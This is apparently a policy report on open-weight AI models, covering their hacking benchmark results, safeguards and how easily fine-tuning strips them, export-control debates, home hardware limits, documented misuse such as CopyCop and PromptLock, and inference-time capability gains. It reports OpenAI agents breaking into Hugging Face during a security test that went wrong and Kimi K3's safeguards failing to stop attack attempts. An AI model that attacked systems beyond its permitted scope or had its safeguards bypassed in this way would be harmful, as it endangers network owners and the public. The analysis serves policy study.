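The second row comes from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The most serious result is running code of one's choice on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, but it made more progress on the intermediate stages than GLM-5.2, scoring 32% overall compared with 24%.

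Kimi K3 also completed the whole range in one of its ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, only about three months earlier, and the best closed models now succeed in six or seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot then published the weights under a custom licence, as TechInformed reported.

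The joint assessment was preliminary. The agencies could run only a few of their tests on Kimi K3, so they based their overall estimate of its ability on the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, so an ordinary customer of a closed model would get less help than the tests suggest.

According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai thought its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that in August it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models on Epoch AI's cyber index, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would be about the start of 2026, before the jump in April.

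Two commercial tests suggest a smaller gap. A Security, an Israeli company, planted flaws in purpose-built web applications and had seven models look for them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%. But each test network contained only 14 flaws, so DeepSeek's lead over Google's model was one flaw per network. The models also worked inside the company's own attack software, which may have narrowed the differences between them.

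The American company Vals ran the other test, on simulated company networks. DeepSeek's model completed 73% of the tasks and Daybreak, an OpenAI hacking model reserved for trusted partners, completed 81%, according to The Geek's Russian report *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. If that result holds up, vetting Daybreak's users does less to limit attackers, because they could use DeepSeek's model instead.

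Closed models have also improved. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, solved the range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately plant a route through it. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so with a lag of six to seven months, a comparable model would be available to everyone in March or April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and Kimi K3's result of zero out of 41 is a reason to think that the hardest skills take longer to copy.

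### What can developers do before release?

Most safeguards are behaviors that a developer trains into a finished model, such as refusing to discuss nerve agents. Anyone who has the weights can remove these safeguards quickly and cheaply. Developers have therefore looked for protections that still work once the weights are public, and the most promising is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

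Developers can **filter the training data**, as Evo 2's developers did when they excluded viruses that infect humans. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by researchers from AISI, the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, tested the idea on language models. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which automatic filters had removed text relevant to biological threats. They then trained the filtered models on the missing subject, as an attacker might. The models withstood up to 300 million tokens of this training. AISI says filtering is more than ten times as effective against such attacks as defences added after training, and that it causes no significant loss of performance elsewhere.

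That is a large improvement on a very weak starting point. The heaviest attack in the study used about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the 6 × N × D formula, or seven hours on a single H100 chip. An attacker may find the text harder to get than the chip, since 300 million tokens is well over 200 million words on a specialised subject. But the study doesn't show that a filtered model would resist a well-funded group, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on a frontier-sized model.

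The researchers also found a way around the protection that needs no training. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone gives it that information, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore helps most when the information is hard to find online.

Filtering training data also suits some subjects better than others. A chatbot can remain useful to nearly all its customers without detailed knowledge of virology. Hacking is harder to cut out, because a programmer who wants to fix a flaw needs to understand how someone would exploit it. Filters make mistakes, too, and can lower the quality of the remaining data. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported looking into filtering, but AISI says the details of their methods, and how well they work, are not public.

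**Tamper resistance.** Other researchers accept that the model has learned a dangerous ability and try to train it so that later fine-tuning can't restore it. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues re-examined this and similar defences the same year and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. They warned that such defences are very hard to evaluate, because a test covers only the attacks its designers thought of. AISI still considers current methods easy to undo within minutes.

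**Worst-case testing.** A developer can also test how dangerous its model would be in the wrong hands before deciding whether to publish it. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Its researchers trained the larger of the two models to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The trained model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" level of danger in both subjects. In biology it was slightly ahead of some existing open models, but OpenAI considered the lead too small to change what was possible and published the gpt-oss weights.

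This is a much better test than asking a chatbot forbidden questions and counting the refusals. Its result can still go out of date, because attackers will be able to combine the same weights with tools and training methods that didn't exist in summer 2025. The company that ran the test and interpreted the result also had a model to launch. AISI would like auditors to have full access to the weights for this kind of test. It counts such audits, along with data filtering, among the most important measures available, but says no current method can guarantee safety.

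None of these measures involves counting FLOP. A compute threshold could at most require large developers to use them, and that requirement would not have applied to the open models in the table above.

### Should governments restrict open weights?

Open models have advantages. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and a business can build on one without worrying that the supplier will change or withdraw it. Safety researchers need access to weights for some of their work. Open models also save small companies money. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm a16z that about 80% of startups using open models rely on Chinese ones, and argues that a ban would hurt British firms that can't afford models from the big American labs.

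Defenders also need open-weight models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, during a security test that went wrong. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to help defend itself. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) pointed out that a ban on Chinese models would have prevented Hugging Face from doing so.

Opponents of restrictions rely mainly on the idea of marginal risk. They argue that a new open model should be judged by how much it adds to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks, closed models and earlier open models. If it adds very little, a ban has drawbacks and prevents hardly any harm. OpenAI reasoned this way about gpt-oss.

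The formula for F shows where this argument is strong, because keeping one model off the list lowers the minimum only if that model would have been the best on it. Chinese open models currently lead, so an American law against American open models would barely affect what a criminal can download. Just Security adds that such a law would push universities, governments and startups around the world toward Chinese models.

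But marginal risk is a poor guide to a series of releases. Kimi K3 scored eight percentage points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, and the next model may score another eight points higher. Each increase can look small while the total becomes large, and nobody can reverse a release. A government that considers only what the next model adds may never find a reason to object. It could instead decide in advance to object to publishing any model that reaches a certain level of ability, such as giving reliable help with a biological weapon, regardless of what is already available.

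### The American dispute

The argument became urgent in July 2026, when Kimi K3 rose to near the top of the rankings and American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", Lawfare reported. Technology companies replied with a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by the time Kommersant published *Победа открытых весов* ("The victory of open weights"). The signatories argued that restrictions could weaken competition and drive development out of the United States without guaranteeing safety. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, they also asked policymakers to distinguish ordinary distillation, which every large lab uses, from unlawful copying.

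The signatories had commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia sells chips for running open models, and Microsoft and Google rent access to them. OpenAI signed late, and its position is unclear. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, which undercut their prices. Anthropic publicly opposed blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). A company can oppose a blanket ban and still want action against particular models, the approach the White House reportedly preferred.

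The case for restriction rests partly on CAISI's tests. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, cited five CAISI reports on Chinese open models since January 2025. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. This suggests that DeepSeek took less care, but it is weaker evidence for restricting only Chinese models, because a determined criminal could remove the safeguards from an American open model too.

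According to Kommersant, the administration decided on 4 August to leave open models alone, including foreign ones, and to apply its new review rules only to closed frontier models. CEPA describes a voluntary arrangement in which labs let the authorities see frontier models 30 days before release. This gives officials an early look only at models that a company could withdraw later. If irreversibility matters, they have more reason to review open models before release, because nobody can withdraw those afterwards. An article in Tech Policy Press similarly argues that there is no reason to exempt open models from the duty to reduce foreseeable risks, though it calls banning them a terrible idea.

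Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes putting more responsibility on the companies that provide access to models. That could work for the many customers who use an open model through a cloud service, because the service can monitor them, but it would not affect anyone who runs the model privately.

### Export controls and free speech

Export controls are the most obvious legal tool, and the United States has tried them on weights. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 required licences to export the weights of the most compute-intensive closed models, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, and the Commerce Department formally repealed it in November 2026, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

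*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts a stricter attempt in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government later relented. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* describes how the episode increased interest in open models, which no government could switch off. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 at about the same time.

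The order worked because Anthropic still controlled the models. For open weights, a licence requirement would have to apply before publication, and the developer would have to know who was downloading the file. Just Security argues that such identity checks would destroy the openness that makes these models useful and would do little about misuse inside the United States. Khawam thinks export controls can still help if they apply before the developer loses control.

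An American licensing system would also face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to require permission before someone publishes. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about exporting encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Weights are harder to classify because they are published information, but people don't read them to learn what someone thinks. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections anyway.

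### China's draft rules

As long as Chinese companies publish the best open models, Beijing's decision matters most for how capable a model anyone can get. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026).

On 16 October the ministry published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. A company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out:

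- The developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It is among the world's leading models, which means a top-ten place in a recognised ranking for performance, usage, safety or some other quality.

As of 20 October, the compute test alone would have covered no released Chinese model, because none had reached 10^26 FLOP. The largest training runs had used about 2 × 10^25. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, met the size threshold of 2 trillion parameters. Chinese developers are short of chips and often build very large models that use only a small part of their weights for each token, which keeps training compute low. The size test covers more of these models, but a developer could avoid it by staying just under the threshold. The third test is harder to evade but much vaguer, because rankings differ.

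The ministry gave the misuse of AI against critical infrastructure as one reason for the rules, but it doesn't seem to want to end open models. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that exports involving open-source AI would get simplified treatment, such as automatic licences. If the licences are automatic, the rules will give Beijing a record of releases and a way to stop one later, but they won't slow publication much for now. They may even speed it up at first, since companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, as ChinaTalk points out.

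Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October. The licensing rules were still a draft on 20 November, five days after the deadline for comments, when Akin published *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Akin wrote that the range of activities companies must register was also unsettled. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be how the ministry intends to find out about open releases.

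## What can people run on their own hardware?

Anyone can download the best open-weight models, but very few people own a computer that can run them. The main obstacle is memory, because the chip needs fast access to every weight in the model.

### How much memory does a model need?

The weights take up roughly

M = N × b / 8

bytes, where N is the number of parameters and b is the number of bits per parameter. Developers traditionally store each weight in 16 bits, so a 30-billion-parameter model takes 60 GB. At 4 bits it takes 15 GB. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost under $2,500 in August 2025, has 32 GB of memory, so only the 4-bit version fits.

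Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026). Even at 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Holding them would require 44 of those cards, which would cost about $110,000 in total.

A running model needs some memory beyond the weights. It keeps intermediate results for every token of the conversation (the "KV cache") so that the chip doesn't have to recalculate them for each new word. Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for a cache of 8,000 tokens and another 2 GB for the software. On those assumptions, an RTX 5090 can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters, and the older RTX 4090, with 24 GB, about 27 billion. Reasoning models write much longer answers, so they need a larger cache. With a cache for 20,000 tokens, the same formula lowers the RTX 5090's limit to about 25 billion, although there are ways to shrink the cache.

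Quantization means storing weights at lower precision. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16. In a common method, software divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. If the scale is 0.1, the 16 values run from −0.8 to 0.7, and a weight of 0.337 rounds to 0.3. The scales also take up storage, so Epoch AI counts 0.54 bytes per weight at 4 bits instead of 0.5.

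This rounding makes the model slightly worse. Epoch AI treats 4 bits as a typical compromise and warns that more extreme quantization tends to make quality much worse. Someone whose card has too little memory can also keep part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory, but the model then runs much more slowly.

Many of the largest open models use only a small part of their weights for each token. This doesn't save memory, because the next token may need a different part. The design helps these models stay below a training compute threshold, but the memory it requires makes them harder to run at home.

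The table compares some large models that the investor Tunguz (2026) counted among the open releases of summer 2026 with smaller, older ones.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | RTX 5090 cards to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 |
| Qwen 3.8 (Alibaba, preview) | 2.4 trillion | 1,200 GB | 38 |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | 975 billion | 488 GB | 16 |
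| Qwen3 30B (Alibaba) | 31 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 22 billion | 11 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 8 billion | 4 GB | 1 |

People therefore can't run the strongest open models at home. When a government institute finds that Kimi K3 can break into a small company's network, the result applies to anyone who can buy or rent a few dozen chips, including states, businesses and well-funded criminal groups. It doesn't yet apply to a teenager with a gaming computer. Renting chips also leaves a record with the cloud provider, while running a model on a graphics card at home doesn't.

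### How good are the models that fit on one card?

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on a single gaming card with the best models of any kind. It plotted both groups' scores over time and measured how many months the home models were behind:

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, questions from many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
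| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers | 12.4 months |

A version of Qwen3 30B released in July 2025 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's o1, released the previous December, had scored 52. But about a week later GPT-5 scored 69, so the Qwen model matched the previous year's frontier but was still far behind the current one.

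Epoch AI cautioned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer. The longest lag came from users' votes, which lends this some support, though developers can tune models to please voters too. Epoch AI also assumed 4-bit weights when it worked out which models would fit, but it took the scores from leaderboards and developers' reports instead of testing the compressed versions. On home hardware, the models may perform slightly worse than their scores indicate.

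Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) drew the policy conclusion that any ability that appears at the frontier is likely to be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". The evidence does not support a claim this broad, because three of the four measures are based on exam-style tests, and on the fourth the lag was already over a year. None of them measures whether a model can spend hours breaking into a network, which takes a long memory of earlier steps as well as knowledge.

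The comparison for consumer cards has no proper update for 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page had new entries up to the end of October 2026, but none updated it. Epoch's four-month lag for 2026 covers open models of any size, including those that need a rack of chips. In May 2026 a hobbyist blog, Intelligibberish (2026), ranked Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 as the best choice for consumer cards and found that even DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash was too big for one card. The blog is weak evidence, but its findings fit the memory arithmetic.

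Osman (2026) forecast in *The Desktop Frontier* that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, around the end of 2027. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from early 2026. If Osman is right, a home computer would reach that level nearly two years after the frontier did, a much longer lag than Epoch AI measured on general tests. His forecast is a practitioner's guess, but he was arguing for home computing, so he had little reason to be pessimistic.

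### How much compute would a harmful campaign need?

The gap to the frontier may not matter for many harms, because an old model is good enough to cause them. Puri, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, estimated how much hardware a propagandist or fraudster would need to run small open models privately.

The tenfold yearly fall in model size that Puri reported comes from a public leaderboard, where he averaged each model's scores on six tests. For each average score, he used the 25th percentile of size among the models that reached it, so that one unusually small model couldn't distort the result. The tenfold fall was for an average score of 35%, when the best model on the leaderboard scored 52%. Puri's paper is dated January 2026, but the leaderboard closed in February 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the fall describes roughly 2024 and the models are now old.

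Puri then simulated four campaigns, each loosely modelled on a real case:

| Campaign | Real case | What the models had to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets about the Brexit referendum | 50,000 to 100,000 posts in 15 to 30 days |
| Targeted phishing | Emails from fake colleagues that cost the American company Ubiquiti over $46 million in 2015 | 2,500 to 25,000 messages in 15 to 30 days |
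| Voice fraud | Calls that imitate a relative in distress | A spoken reply within 1 to 2 seconds |
| Deepfakes | DeepNude, a 2019 program that made fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs | 75,000 to 150,000 images in 50 to 100 days |

Puri measured how much computing each kind of output took on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. He then simulated many combinations of message length, image quality, deadline and model size, with text models of up to 30 billion parameters. He took the range that covered 95% of the results and widened it tenfold in both directions. The higher limit allows for work he had left out, such as researching the victims, and the lower one allows for more efficient software.

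A single V100 or Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could cover much of the range for every campaign. Neither was under American export controls. Ten V100s exceeded the top of the range for each campaign, and Puri estimated that they would cost a few thousand dollars on eBay.

A short calculation shows why so little is enough. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so writing T tokens takes

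C ≈ 2 × N × T

The most demanding version of the disinformation campaign has a 30-billion-parameter model write 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens:

2 × (30 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) = 6 × 10^17 FLOP

The EU's training threshold is about 17 million times higher than the compute this job uses. Spread over 15 days, the job requires fewer than eight tokens a second. A graphics card has to read the model's weights from memory for each token it writes. An RTX 5090 can read about 1,800 GB a second, so with a 15 GB model it could in theory write about 120 tokens a second.

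Voice fraud takes very little computation in total, but each reply must come quickly because the victim won't wait. Puri simulated one conversation at a time. A gang that wanted to hold 100 calls at once would need much more hardware, but it could make the calls one after another instead.

### Would the campaigns work?

Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters could carry out these campaigns, though some of the evidence he cites is direct. Hackenburg and colleagues found that open models with as few as 7 billion parameters wrote more persuasive political messages than a human control group, and did about as well as many larger models.

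Puri's evidence on phishing is less direct. It comes from Claude 3.5, a closed model whose phishing emails were as persuasive as those written by human experts. Puri notes that several small open models have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in users' votes on a chatbot leaderboard, but those votes don't show that the models are better at deceiving people.

The simulations also leave out much of what makes a campaign difficult. Puri assumes that the phishing gang already controls the company email accounts it writes from. A disinformation network needs thousands of social media accounts that the platform doesn't delete, and readers who believe the posts. Puri says the Brexit campaign is thought to have influenced the vote, but the number of tweets doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Cheap computing isn't enough to make any of these campaigns succeed, but it does mean that a shortage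 of computing is unlikely to stop them.

Puri accepts that compute rules can still limit harms that grow with scale, such as automated drone swarms and mass surveillance.

### Do ordinary users need more compute than criminals?

Puri also estimated the compute for five legitimate jobs and concluded that each needed more than any of the campaigns:

| Job | Puri's estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training a system that recommends advertisements | 10^18 to 10^19 |
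| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins with AlphaFold | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of autonomous driving | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Screening a day's email for 1,000 employees | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10^13 to 10^14 |

His own figures don't support that conclusion for all five. By the formula above, the disinformation campaign takes between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 FLOP, depending on the model and the number of posts, which is more than his figures for the email filter or the call centre. The email filter estimate also contains a mistake. If 1,000 employees each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens, the filter must read 10 million tokens, but the paper counts 800,000. The corrected figure is about 10^16 FLOP, the same as the smallest version of the disinformation campaign.

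Harmful and ordinary jobs still overlap in size, and this weaker conclusion is enough for Puri's argument. Because of the overlap, a regulator can't distinguish a propagandist from a biology laboratory by the amount of computation each uses. Thresholds low enough to catch the propagandist would also catch the laboratory.

### Who has misused models on their own machines?

The best-documented case is CopyCop, a covert Russian influence network that set up more than 300 fake websites in the first nine months of 2025, many posing as local newspapers in the United States, France and Germany. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that the network probably rewrites real news articles with one of two modified versions of Llama 3 8B, from which other people had removed the safeguards. Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, reportedly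 helped pay for the servers.

At 4 bits this model needs only 4 GB of memory, so an ordinary laptop can run it. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the 6 × N × D formula took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 7% of the EU threshold. A laptop could also generate enough text for a disinformation campaign. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* reports that CopyCop published over 19,000 articles a month before there was evidence that it ran its own models. If each article had 1,000 tokens, that would be about seven tokens a second.

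The network had a reason to avoid commercial chatbots. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who Recorded Future says very likely runs the websites, complained publicly that Western models were biased against Russia. He also asked the state news agency TASS for articles to use in fine-tuning. In an interview with French media, he showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

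But the small model has caused problems. Some of CopyCop's published articles contain the model's replies to its operators, including requests for clearer instructions. Recorded Future thinks that removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at following instructions, and that this probably holds the network back. The rewritten news mainly makes the websites look genuine, while deepfakes and fake interviews with whistleblowers spread more widely. Of 35 new websites aimed at Americans, 29 had so far published only recycled news.

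Another well-known example is PromptLock, which the security company ESET discovered in August 2025 and called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware steals or locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money. Infosecurity Magazine explains that PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b to write new attack scripts during the attack. The infected computer didn't have to download the model, because it connected to a remote server already running it. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* later explained that the program came from an academic study rather than a crime. OpenAI had published gpt-oss that August, so the researchers needed only weeks to turn it into working ransomware. Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI couldn't have reported the operators, because their requests never reached its servers.

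Defenders sometimes run their own models. Lawfare reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyze the July 2026 break-in because closed models' safeguards interfered. The analysis involved real attack commands, and the companies providing the closed models couldn't tell whether the user was a victim or an attacker.

Most documented criminal use of AI still involves closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI. Its examples include a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance and investment fraud. Closed models are more capable and easier to use, so many criminals may accept the risk of losing an account. This evidence doesn't show that crime has already moved to home computers.

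But this evidence is a poor guide to how much crime involves privately run models. OpenAI and Anthropic can search their own records for misuse and publish what they find, but nobody has such records for privately run models. Puri expects bans by these companies to make offline models more attractive to criminals. CopyCop's operators also published the model's replies and showed their script to journalists, mistakes a more cautious group would avoid.

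## How much can be added to finished models by adapting or combining them?

The test scores in the last two sections are mostly for models as their developers released them. But anyone who has a model, or just an account with the company that runs it, can often get better results without training a new one. They can give it more time on each problem, connect it to tools, fine-tune it on a narrow subject, or combine several models. Most of this adds nothing to the training compute, so a threshold based on training compute doesn't account for it.

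Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements "non-model gains". They distinguish three sources: more computation at inference, the system someone builds around the model, and restricted assets such as classified data. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, whose models are subject to the rules they discuss. They argue that a developer can test a model thoroughly before release and still not foresee what capabilities other people will get from it.

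### More computation at inference

A model can use more computation on a question by writing out a longer chain of reasoning or by making many separate attempts. Long reasoning helped earlier models little, but it became much more useful in late 2024, when developers started using reinforcement learning to train models for it.

The value of repeated attempts is easy to calculate. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

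P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate of one attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | Attempts needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 2,302 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | 230 |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | 45 |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 11 |

A model that almost always fails can become fairly reliable this way, provided someone can recognise the right answer when it turns up.

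Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers once might take only 10^24 in a model that samples many times. These figures are illustrative, not experimental, but an older result shows a gap of the same size. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) examines DeepMind's AlphaCode programming models. A version with 300 million parameters and a million attempts at each problem did better than a version with 9 billion parameters and 1,000 attempts, although the larger model had taken about 100 times more compute to train.

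To do this, the small model used roughly 33 times as much inference compute per problem, because each attempt took about a thirtieth as much compute but it made 1,000 times as many attempts. If each program was 500 tokens long, the extra inference would cancel out the saving on training after about 230,000 problems. A company with millions of customers would therefore do better to train the larger model, but an attacker with one target would do better to use the small one.

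The formula overestimates how much repeated attempts help when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 10%, and putting 10% into the formula gives a 99.5% chance of success after 50 attempts. But the model will solve only half the tasks, because every attempt at the others fails for the same reason.

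Attempts on a real target also affect each other. Kimi K3 got through AISI's entire simulated company network in one run out of ten. If the true success rate were 10% and each run were independent, an attacker would need 22 runs for a 90% chance of getting through at least once. But the simulated network had no defenders, and a real company might lock the attacker out after a few failed attempts. The 10% figure is also uncertain, since one success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

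Then there is the problem of recognising a right answer. A hacker knows at once whether a password works, and a programmer can run a program against some tests. For many other tasks the check itself makes mistakes. If it accepts every right answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With p at 1% and f at 5%, this comes to 17%, so about five in six accepted answers are wrong. More attempts don't improve that share. In biology, the only reliable check may be a laboratory experiment. Arc Institute's scientists had to test 285 phage designs to find the 16 that worked.

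*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to benefit from many attempts without an outside checker. The model writes 16 solutions to a problem. Software then draws 16 random groups of four from these solutions, and the model reads each group and writes an improved solution. The 16 new solutions replace the old ones, and this repeats until there have been ten rounds, or 160 solutions in all. The final answer is a random pick from the last round.

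They tried this on a model from Alibaba with only 4 billion parameters and compared it with simpler ways of using 160 attempts:

| Test | One attempt | Model checks its own 160 attempts | Most common answer of 160 | Recursive self-aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-25, competition mathematics | 43.9% | 48.2% | 68.3% | 73.2% |
| HMMT-25, competition mathematics | 27.2% | 32.8% | 35.0% | 47.6% |
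| LiveCodeBench-v6, programming | 49.6% | 50.9% | not applicable | 56.7% |
| SuperGPQA, graduate-level knowledge | 41.9% | 46.2% | 48.2% | 47.4% |

With this method, the small model matched DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini (high), an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, on some of the tests. At 4 bits per weight it needs 2 GB of memory, so almost any laptop can hold it. Alibaba says it trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which for a model of this size means 9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 9% of the EU's 10^25 threshold. The method also adds little inference compute. If each solution is 8,000 tokens long, writing and rereading them all takes about 5 × 10^16 FLOP per problem, which one H100 chip can do in less than two minutes at 50% utilisation.

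The comparison is uneven because the larger models didn't use the method, which improves stronger models as well. With it, Google's Gemini 3 Flash went from 37.8% to 59.3% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test, and overtook Gemini 3 Deep Think at about a tenth of the cost. The small model also gained far less on programming and knowledge than on mathematics. Thinking for longer doesn't supply facts the model never learned. Venkatraman and colleagues also found that the method's success rate levels off near the share of problems for which at least one of the 16 candidates is right. Recombining the candidates rarely produces the right idea if none of them contains it.

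Using more compute at inference also narrows the gap between open and closed models. Goemans and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model trained with less than half the compute set as the EU threshold, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

### Tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning

A language model by itself only produces text. A scaffold is software that turns the text into actions. When the model writes a command, such as a web search or an instruction to run a program, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. The model then uses the result to generate its next response. Many scaffolds also keep notes for the model, let it try again after an error, or split a job among several copies of it.

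Google's Big Sleep, a well-known example of scaffolding, gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. In 2024 it became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. A good scaffold takes skill and some compute to build, but once someone publishes the design, anyone can copy it. Kembery calls such techniques "capability keys" because they spread online and unlock abilities in existing models.

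In 2023 Davidson and colleagues tried to measure all improvements of this kind on one scale. If a technique raises a model trained with C FLOP to a level that would otherwise take C′ FLOP, its compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. When a technique needed fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

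| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Inference cost compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts and mathematics | 0.1% | the same |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| A second model picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
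| An agent that plans, searches and learns from its errors | over 10 on a programming test | none | 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | over 67 on hard mathematics, about 5 on easier tests | 10% | the same |

The training compute of CopyCop's Llama 3 8B was 7% of the EU threshold. A technique with a gain of 20 would make it as good, on one kind of task, as a model trained with 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but a regulator counting training operations would still put it at 7%.

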